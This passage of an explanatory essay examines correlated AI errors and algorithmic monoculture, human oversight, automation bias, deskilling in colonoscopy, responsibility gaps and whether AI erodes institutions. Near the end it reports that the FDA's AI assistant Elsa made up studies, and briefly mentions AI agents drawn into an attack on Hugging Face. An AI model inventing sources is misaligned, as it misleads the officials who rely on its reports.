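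Mistakes in the answer key may also inflate these figures. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is counted as making the same error, and the best models are the most likely to answer correctly. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same answer. A person would have to check these questions to find out whether the mistake was in the models' answers or in the key.

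*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a vote. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, worse than the best single model, at 90.5 per cent. If errors were independent, 15 models that were each right 75 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority about 98 per cent of the time. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but a lawyer looking at the 15 answers would not know which to believe.

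### Turned down by everyone

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture, borrowed from the farming practice of growing a single crop, for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, firms can rank job applicants with a shared algorithm or use their own judgement. The algorithm is more accurate than any one firm's judgement, so each firm has a reason to adopt it, but the firms together can end up with worse employees than if they had all used their own judgement. If the algorithm underrates the best applicant, every firm that uses it passes her over. A firm using its own judgement makes more mistakes overall but may not make that one, so it may still choose her.

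Kleinberg and Raghavan focused on the harm to employers, while others, including Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, focused on the applicant, whom every employer may reject for the same bad reason.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for such people in the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a machine-learning model for each position compared their play with that of current employees. The company reused the results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect applications to several employers. The models, which were not language models, did not recommend about 42 per cent of applications, and employers usually rejected those without human review.

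Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendation, as did 4 per cent of those who applied for ten. If each position had independently turned down 42 per cent of its applicants, the figure for four positions would have been about 3 per cent. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using each position's own rejection rate, and still found more people rejected for every position they applied for than chance would produce.

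Some of that excess would exist without any software, because independent employers would also tend to reject weaker applicants. To show that software made the difference, Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier study in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that study, the number of applicants rejected everywhere matched the prediction for independent decisions. However, the researchers had designed the applicants to be equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to agree on whom to reject. The comparison therefore probably overstates the effect of sharing a vendor.

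A simulation in the same paper gives better evidence. The researchers had 495 of the vendor's models score 939 real applicants, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But when the researchers simulated a fairly realistic choice of positions, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

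### When sharing a model reduces errors

A shared model may still be the better choice if it is accurate enough. Two different checkers that each miss 5 per cent of errors, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5, together miss 2.6 per cent. A single model that misses 2 per cent would catch more errors than the pair.

Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they simulated job markets in which employers ranked real CVs with language models. Employers were most likely to hire the best-suited applicants when they used the latest and most accurate models, even though these models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random. When every employer used the same model, the applicants who got jobs tended to get jobs they preferred, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Sending many applications also helped less. Sending 30 instead of one roughly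 doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when employers chose at random.

Raghavan now thinks the critics of monoculture go too far. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes total exclusion more likely. They give more weight to the objection that one algorithm supplies less information than several, but they don't think it is decisive in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from a mathematical model of hiring that monoculture seems to pose no serious risk to overall welfare.

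These arguments are more convincing for hiring than for most of the systems discussed so far. The number of jobs is roughly fixed, so when every employer turns down the same applicant, somebody else gets the offer. But in medicine, if every hospital's software misses the same kind of tumour, no other patient benefits, and a patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital gets the same wrong answer.

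### Two failures without a shared AI model

An average error rate is also a poor guide to what happens when a shared component fails everywhere on the same day. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a file that required 21 inputs from a program that supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), its tests missed the mismatch partly because they allowed the last input to match anything. The faulty file was not part of the company's AI.

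The crash affected less than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many of these belonged to organisations that run critical services. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. They measured which systems stopped responding over the internet, so their figures don't show how many patients were harmed. If a hospital sent patients to a neighbouring one during the outage, the neighbour's computers may have been down too.

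CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and lets customers decide when to install them. Hospitals can also stagger updates to an AI model, though this won't catch subtle errors unless somebody checks the model's answers at each stage.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows that programs written by different firms can also fail together. According to the American regulators' official account, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), an investment company in Kansas used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, each a bet on an index of American shares. The program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' programs began buying the contracts and quickly reselling them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only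 about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, which led the selling program to sell more.

Having many suppliers did not protect the market, because their programs were tightly coupled through it. An automatic five-second pause in trading helped stop the fall in prices. Circuit breakers like this should also work for AI traders, since an exchange can monitor prices whatever software the traders use, but a welfare agency has no comparable price to monitor.

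### Can institutions still buy diversity?

These precedents favour Norvig's side. The assumption that failures are independent was already doubtful before AI, and engineers dealt with this by combining suppliers and methods that were likely to fail differently. Whether that remedy still works depends on how different the available models are.

Buying from several suppliers helps to some extent. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers with the same vacancy each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all had used one model, 75 per cent of applicants would have had no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent had none. If each employer had instead picked applicants independently at random, only 0.3 per cent would have had none. Some applicants were presumably unsuitable and should have had no interview, but the models' choices were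 clearly much less independent than the number of models suggested.

Excellent models that fail in different ways may also become harder to find. Only a few companies train the leading models, those models learn from much of the same public text, and the better models in Kim and colleagues' data made more similar errors.

A less accurate checker can be the better choice if its errors are independent of the main model's. Suppose a hospital's main model misses 2 per cent of dangerous prescriptions. If the hospital adds a second leading model that also misses 2 per cent, and the correlation between the two models' misses is 0.5, both will miss about 1 per cent. If it instead adds a simple table of maximum doses that misses 10 per cent, independently of the model, both will miss 0.2 per cent.

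Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system, in use in the 1980s, in which two programs controlled the signals. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red, so the railway did not have to know which program was right. An agency could likewise send an official every case on which two models disagree, but it would miss cases on which both make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends better models or "grounding", which means tying a model's answers to reliable sources such as the text of the law. People can provide a different kind of check, but only if they form their own opinion before they see the model's.

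For most uses, then, AI makes an old difficulty larger, but institutions can still deal with it if they look for a different method, not just a different brand. The exception is work that only a large learned model can do, such as interpreting a long and muddled complaint. No table or sensor can check that work, and buying a second model adds little if all the capable models make similar mistakes. For such work, the old remedy could fail altogether, leaving people as the only independent check.

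A hospital can arrange its own second checks, but an employer cannot stop its competitors from buying the same screening software. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Kim and colleagues note, however, that researchers have rarely examined what happens when several firms share an algorithm. Every employer could pass its own audit even if all of them rejected the same person. Bommasani and colleagues could count such people only because one vendor gave them access to its records, under an agreement that ended in December 2025.

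## Can people still supervise the system and answer for its mistakes?

When only a large learned model can do the work, a person may be the only independent check an institution has left. Designers kept people in automated systems long before such models existed, partly to have the kind of operator Franssen described, who can rescue the system when its design falls short. Automating the last few tasks can also cost more than it saves. And the public may refuse to accept a dangerous system with nobody in charge, because people want someone to answer for the harm it does.

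*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions for that person. Someone "in the loop" approves each decision, as a radiologist does when she signs every report an AI system drafts. Someone "on the loop" watches the system and steps in when it goes wrong, which was the operator's job in the Tempe test car. Someone "over the loop" sets the objectives and reviews overall results, like a hospital director who reads the monthly error figures. In all three positions, the person must be able to recognise a mistake and have the power to act on it.

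### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation makes supervision harder. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where automatic controls handled normal operation and people took over when something went wrong.

1. Designers see the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator keeps the tasks that they could not work out how to automate.
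2. One of these tasks is taking over in an emergency. This requires manual skill and knowledge of the process, and both fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After years of watching the controls, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner.
3. She also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An emergency does not allow for that.
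4. Emergencies call for unusual actions, so they demand more skill than normal running does.
5. The operator's other task is monitoring. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do it for her, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.
6. The company installed the computer because it makes decisions better than the operator. She therefore cannot check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

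The loss of skill may not show at first. Bainbridge thought the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills. She also pointed out that the most successful systems, where operators rarely have to step in, may need the most spending on training.

The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 fits this account closely. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little training in flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft and did not recover it. All 228 people on board died.

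Bainbridge suggested several remedies. A process that can stop safely should shut itself down. Operators should run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so trainers should teach general strategies as well as set responses. When an automatic system fails, the failure should be obvious. If a failure would happen too fast for people to respond and have unacceptable consequences, and no automatic response is reliable enough, engineers should not build the plant.

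The advice to make failures obvious is hard to apply to language models, because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. Practising the work by hand also becomes a less practical safeguard as the volume grows. A tribunal clerk who summarises one appeal a day without the model still cannot take over from a model that summarises a thousand.

### What does a person add to a model?

An operator who checks a computer that outperforms her might make the results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. It expresses each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

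The same three researchers returned to the question with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set.

| Comparison | Experiments to mid-2023, mostly older AI | Generative AI, to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

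People did better with AI than without it, but on average a person and an AI working together did worse than whichever of them did better alone. The loss looks larger for generative AI, but the margins of error overlap widely, so this is not good evidence that the problem has grown.

The earlier analysis also found that the result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the two together did better than either alone (+0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of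 the time and the two together 90 per cent. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

Some algebra shows how demanding the supervisor's job becomes as the AI improves. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability A. The supervisor reverses a share w of its wrong answers and a share s of its right ones. The pair is then right with probability

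A(1 − s) + (1 − A)w

A person who reviews an AI's answers improves on its accuracy only if s < w(1 − A)/A, where A is the share of answers the AI gets right, w is the share of its mistakes she corrects, and s is the share of its correct answers she makes wrong. If she corrects half of its mistakes and the AI is right 73 per cent of the time, she must spoil less than about 18 per cent of its correct answers to improve on it. If the AI is right 98 per cent of the time, that limit falls to about 1 per cent.

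Doctors face the same difficulty. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

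These experiments mostly measure average performance, but a safety supervisor is there for the rare case that could kill someone, so the results are not enough to conclude that hospitals should remove the doctor. A nurse who slows the work and sometimes wrongly overrules the software may still be worth having if she stops one fatal dose. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks or is theoretical. That research therefore shows little about what supervisors do at work.

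A weakness of *AutoAnalysis* is that AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, while the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on a different family of models, checked more, but Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors. Also, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone.

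Their most useful result for designers is that pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. But it agrees with *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), which argues that people should solve problems together with AI instead of watching it and intervening when it fails. For example, a doctor who examines the patient herself has information that the software lacks, and she keeps her skills in practice.

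### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Researchers first studied it in aviation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 study of simulated flying in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

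Medical AI produces the same effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80 and 20 per cent.

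Supervision also depends on how much effort it takes to correct the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work. An agency that asks officials for a written justification each time they overrule the software, but not when they agree with it, therefore encourages them to agree.

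People don't always defer to AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that supports referrals to specialists. Researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received the AI's assessment, and did hardly better than chance. The doctors evidently weren't copying it wholesale. But the result does not show whether they would have caught a wrong assessment, and the notes could also have been similar because the AI and the doctors usually agreed.

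### Do people lose the skill to take over?

Colonoscopy offers a rare chance to test in real work Bainbridge's claim about fading skill. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software late in 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

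The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients.

That drop is alarming if the software caused it, but the study could not establish the cause. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed nearly twice as many examinations in the second period as in the first. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

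Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) then looked for lasting loss of skill in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
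|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error makes a lasting drop as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely, although the two studies counted different things. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, and they may simply have improved with time.

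The two results can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would point to lower effort or attention more than to lost skill. But if a hospital's software failed one morning, its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish doctors, because they would have used it the day before.

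*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a study that could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would give teams a tool in random order and later test them without it under controlled conditions. A separate randomised training programme would show whether extra practice prevents any decline.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports several randomised experiments on simpler tasks. In one, people solved fraction problems online, about half of them with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5. The researchers then removed the model without warning and set everyone three more problems. After a session of about 15 minutes, those who had used the model solved 71 per cent of these problems, and the others solved 77 per cent. People who said they had mostly asked the model for answers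 did worst, at 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. They had chosen how to use the model, so this gap may partly reflect existing differences between them. Right answers also earned no extra pay, so people who lost the model may have scored lower because they tried less hard.

Users may also misjudge what they can do alone. In a study with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people scored higher while using AI than they did afterwards without it. An employer who tests staff only while they use AI would overestimate how well they can work without it.

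### Is this worse than older automation?

Most of these findings match what researchers already knew. Pilots deferred to automated advice before doctors did, and generative AI has not clearly made human-machine teams perform worse than earlier software did. The evidence for skill loss is no stronger than the earlier evidence for pilots. None of these studies compared AI with older automation on the same task, so claims that AI's effects are larger rest on indirect evidence.

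AI does affect a wider range of skills than older automation. An autopilot reduces a pilot's practice at flying, but a general-purpose model can reduce practice at reading, writing, calculation and diagnosis, and students can use it before they have learned those skills. Bainbridge's concern that later operators will never acquire the skill then applies to many professions at once. The remedy is still training without the machine, but institutions would need much more of it.

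A second difference, which is harder to deal with, is that nobody can check a learned model's medical opinion by verifying that the model followed its rules. An engineer with enough time could do this afterwards for the computers Bainbridge described. The supervisor of a learned model has to judge the opinion itself, which requires the expertise that the model was supposed to make less necessary.

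### When the law requires a supervisor

Lawmakers often respond to doubts about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies legitimise flawed systems because an agency can answer complaints about its software by pointing to the official who makes the final decision.

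In 2019 Green and Yiling Chen tested part of this by giving people descriptions of criminal defendants and asking them to predict who would fail to return for trial or be arrested again. Some also saw an algorithm's risk score. The score improved their predictions, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone and could not reliably tell when the algorithm was wrong. Using the score also led them to raise their risk estimates for black defendants and lower them for white ones. The participants were online workers, not judges, who have more experience and much more at stake.

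Rather than simply remove the person, Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the proposal. The agency would bear the burden of proof, rather than the official who has a few minutes for each case.

The best-known oversight duty is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, overrule the output and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

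The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It is not yet clear how strictly regulators will interpret "effectively". The Act's drafters clearly knew about automation bias, but telling an official about it does not give her the time or information to resist it. The delay gives agencies more than a year to test their staff by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many they catch.

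### Who answers for the mistake?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that there may be nobody to blame when a learning machine causes harm. People hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could roughly predict it and had some control over it. For an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the user for ignoring the instructions. If the machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

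Governments had a similar problem without machines. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, using the example of the Therac-25 radiation machine. Programmers, managers and hospital staff had all contributed to the patient deaths it caused.

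Some philosophers see AI's alleged responsibility gap as another case of the problem of many hands. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a gap opens depends on the responsibilities people choose to assign, not on how complex the technology is. A developer that can't predict a particular error may still know that its model will make errors of that kind. If a hospital lets the model prescribe drugs unsupervised, someone decided to accept that risk and can answer for the decision.

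This reply covers most practical cases, but not all. An inquiry into a disaster that many people contributed to can often find some who knew part of the truth, as it did at the Post Office. With a learned model, everyone may have taken reasonable care and nobody may have known what the model had learned. Even that has a precedent in medicines with side effects that no trial revealed. Governments compensate patients for some of these side effects without requiring proof of fault, which settles who pays but does not give a bereaved family someone to blame.

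Kudina and van de Poel describe work by Filippo Santoni de Sio and colleagues that divides the responsibility gap into four: gaps in blameworthiness, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is roughly the duty to prevent harm. A hospital could accept all legal liability for its software and still have nobody who can explain to a patient why the software gave the wrong advice.

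### Blaming the nearest person

Sometimes the wrong person gets the blame for a system's mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article on accidents with automated systems, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France Flight 447. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, an operator who had only limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

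After the Tempe collision, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been watching a television show, so it was partly fair to blame her. But Uber had left her alone to do the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge considered humanly impossible.

Elish's finding strengthens Green's argument, because a supervisor who can't realistically catch the errors may still be useful to her employer as someone to blame. But the finding does not show that AI is special in this respect, since neither Three Mile Island nor Flight 447 involved a learned component.

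### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", a term from the debate about autonomous weapons, that go beyond having a person in the loop. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. Tracing requires someone in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does.

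Suppose a hospital uses software to recommend drug doses, and its doctors want to protect patients with weak kidneys. If the recommended dose does not fall when a blood test shows kidney damage, the system fails the tracking condition, even if a doctor approves every dose. If the doses are right but the vendor's engineers know nothing about the ward and the doctors know nothing about the software, the system fails the tracing condition, because no single person understands enough to answer for it.

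On this account, people can control a system without operating it directly, as with an automatic brake, which can satisfy both conditions. A supervisor who approves everything may satisfy neither. The account is therefore a better guide for designers than a rule that a person must always decide. Its weakness is that both conditions come in degrees, and it includes no standard for how much understanding is enough. Nobody can be sure that a learned model will follow the doctors' reasons in cases they haven't tested, so the doctors can meet the tracking condition only provisionally.

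### Mistakes that people do not expect

Supervisors also rely on knowing what mistakes look like. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different From Human Mistakes* (2025) that societies have built their checks around human error. Casinos rotate dealers because tired people make mistakes, and surgical teams count their instruments because people forget things. People tend to err when they are tired or know little about a subject, and they often show some doubt. A language model may solve a hard calculus problem and then, with equal confidence, get wrong something a child knows.

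If that is right, an examiner can't infer from a model's correct answers to hard questions that it will get the easy ones right. Many interviews, examinations and spot checks rely on that inference. A senior doctor can sensibly review only a trainee's difficult cases, but someone who checked a model the same way could miss its worst mistakes.

Schneier and Sanders think that institutions can build new checks. They suggest, among other things, asking a model the same question several times in different words and comparing the answers, which a person would not tolerate for long. This catches errors that vary between attempts but misses those the model makes every time. The experiments on shared errors suggest that some mistakes are stable enough to appear in models from different companies. However, testers can find stable mistakes and learn to expect them.

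Other redesigned checks help the supervisor directly. Kudina and van de Poel describe a proposal by Stefan Buijsman and Herman Veluwenkamp, partly modelled on error reduction in aviation, for warnings that give users a specific reason to distrust an output. For example, a warning might show a benefits officer that a risk score rests on conflicting statistical patterns. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed debt cases that courts decide when one side does not respond. Each requirement they reviewed was a narrow question that they could check against documents. An AI assistant that gave citations raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by more than a quarter. Checking these requirements is easier than judging a whole medical opinion.

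Airports use another method that suits rare errors. Their software inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then immediately displays a message that it was a test. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. But a screener who learns at once which threats were fake has less reason to distrust the machine. A hospital could also plant wrong recommendations among its model's real ones, provided it removed them before they reached a patient. Airport staff already know what a gun looks like on an X-ray, but the hospital would first have to find out what its model's mistakes look like, and do so again whenever the supplier changed the model.

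## Does AI change the institutions it is fitted into?

To test whether doctors catch a model's errors, a hospital can mix deliberately wrong recommendations with the model's real ones. This changes the hospital's routines, because someone must write the false recommendations and talk to the doctors who missed them. Staff then arrange part of their work around software that the hospital bought to fit its wards.

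Norvig described people fitting tools into social mechanisms that they had designed themselves. This is simplest if the mechanism doesn't change when the tool is added. When traffic lights replaced police officers, the crossing streams of traffic and the duty to stop remained, so a designer could study the junction, work out what the officer's job required and build a device to do it. If the tool changes the mechanism, the designer's requirements may be out of date by the time she has met them.

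AI can change how an institution works even when its rules stay the same. Suppose a town council plans a road and invites residents to object. Writing a letter takes an evening, so when 400 letters arrive, councillors can infer that many people care a good deal. No rule mentions this effort, but the consultation relies on it. Once residents have an AI assistant that drafts a letter in ten seconds, 400 letters are much weaker evidence of how much people care, even if every letter is sincere.

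If this is common, the argument that AI is familiar is weaker, because a long record of fitting tools into institutions is reassuring only if the institutions could still do their jobs afterwards. Norvig could accept much of this, since he expected rapid automation to require new conventions and safety nets. He could also reply that older tools changed institutions too. Linksvayer (2026), who heads developer policy at the software platform GitHub, compares AI to literacy, which changed how institutions worked without taking over most human decisions. In his view, institutions have always been changing, and people have coped with the changes.

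### Student grants and speeding fines

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch civil servants once awarded student grants by judging each applicant, many of whom they knew. They might give a woman less because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

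The grants office installed its first computers in the mid-1960s to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. A printed letter needs a fixed set of outcomes, which need fixed categories and fixed questions on the form. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decisions. In 1986 a new law, shaped in part by the computer system, set out the assessment in such detail that clerks only had to type in the forms.

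Someone still had to interpret the vague words in the law, and that power passed to the system designers, lawyers and IT specialists who turned the statute into decision trees. Their choices affected every student, although they never met any. An administrative court rejected their reading of the rules on travel expenses.

In the later paper *Automated Discretion* (2020), however, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens cite studies in which officials kept some of their freedom, for example by choosing what to enter into the system. They also think that IT engineers have gained more freedom since 2000. By 2014 computers were making 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit decisions, and they decided about 90 per cent of the country's 11 million annual tax returns.

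People had more time to correct the mistakes of this change at the grants office than in traffic fines. The grants office took about thirty years to complete the change, and it reorganised around 1996, partly because students were complaining so much. Traffic fines changed much faster. Until 1990, a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider why a driver had been speeding. A new law and a new computer system then replaced most of this process at once, and cameras later took over much of the detection. Drivers who could show that a road sign was missing used to have a chance of a lower fine, but the new law did not allow this. At first, the agency that collected the fines did not print its telephone number on them.

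Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI, which would leave time for corrections. The Dutch history suggests that time is not enough, because the Netherlands had decades of experience with computerised decisions and still took years to stop the childcare benefit scandal. The corrections to the grants system came from students who could complain and judges willing to overrule the designers.

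### Expertise, argument and human ties

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) argues that AI damages these sources of correction. Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, use "institutions" to mean the shared norms of a field such as medicine or law, not its hospitals or courts. They reject the idea that AI is a neutral tool that people can use well or badly. They call current AI systems "a death sentence" for civic institutions, even when people use them as intended, and give three reasons.

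AI can change an institution by eroding its expertise. When a senior nurse retires, her successor takes over her knowledge and adapts it to new circumstances. If software has been doing the work, there is no such knowledge to hand over. Individual nurses may lose skill, and the hospital also loses its way of keeping its knowledge up to date.

AI also cuts short the arguments in which people discover that a rule is bad. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a taxpayer who receives a demand for $100,000 because an AI system has found unpaid tax. No official knows how the system reached the figure, so neither the taxpayer nor the official can argue about the rule behind it. They also cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to report a warning of American missiles that turned out to be false. He took a personal risk, whereas an AI system has nothing to lose and its objection carries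 no weight. The break-in at Hugging Face partly supports this argument, because some AI agents refused to take part on ethical grounds and the attack went ahead anyway.

Hartzog and Silbey's remaining worry is isolation. Colleagues learn to respect one another by working through disagreements, and they do less of this if each consults a machine. Hartzog and Silbey cite a 2025 survey about "workslop", AI-generated work that leaves the recipient with more to do. Among people who had received it, 54 per cent thought the sender less creative than before and 42 per cent less trustworthy.

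They also give two examples of American government bodies that used AI in 2025. The so-called Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used AI to combine federal records that agencies had kept apart to protect privacy and due process. It also eliminated jobs whose holders could have resisted questionable decisions. At the FDA, employees reported that Elsa, an AI assistant the agency used in parts of its approval work, made up studies.

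None of this comes close to showing that AI destroys institutions. The survey does not compare these judgments with how people judge a colleague who sends careless work written without AI. The reports about Elsa show that the tool was unreliable, but not that the FDA lowered its standards for approving drugs. In the cost-cutting team's case, political leaders wanted to shrink the agencies and chose AI as one way to do it. They might have done much the same damage with spreadsheets. The FDA has also deliberately changed its procedures by approving some changes to medical devices in advance, which suggests that an institution can adapt to AI without decaying.

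Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, argues in a response quoted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to be. But a tenant who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. The Dutch grants office supports Perlman's point. Before computers removed face-to-face judgement there, officials had used it to pay women less on the assumption that they could sew.

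The law professor Paul Horwitz (2026), reviewing the article for Jotwell, considers the objection that AI threatens journalism no more than the switch from typewriters to computers did. He thinks the objection is valid but misses the article's concern with the social side of institutions. He also has doubts about causes, because trust in institutions and respect for their hierarchies were falling long before generative AI. He suggests that AI may be "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the article warmly but thinks its critique applies to current generative AI and not to every possible kind.

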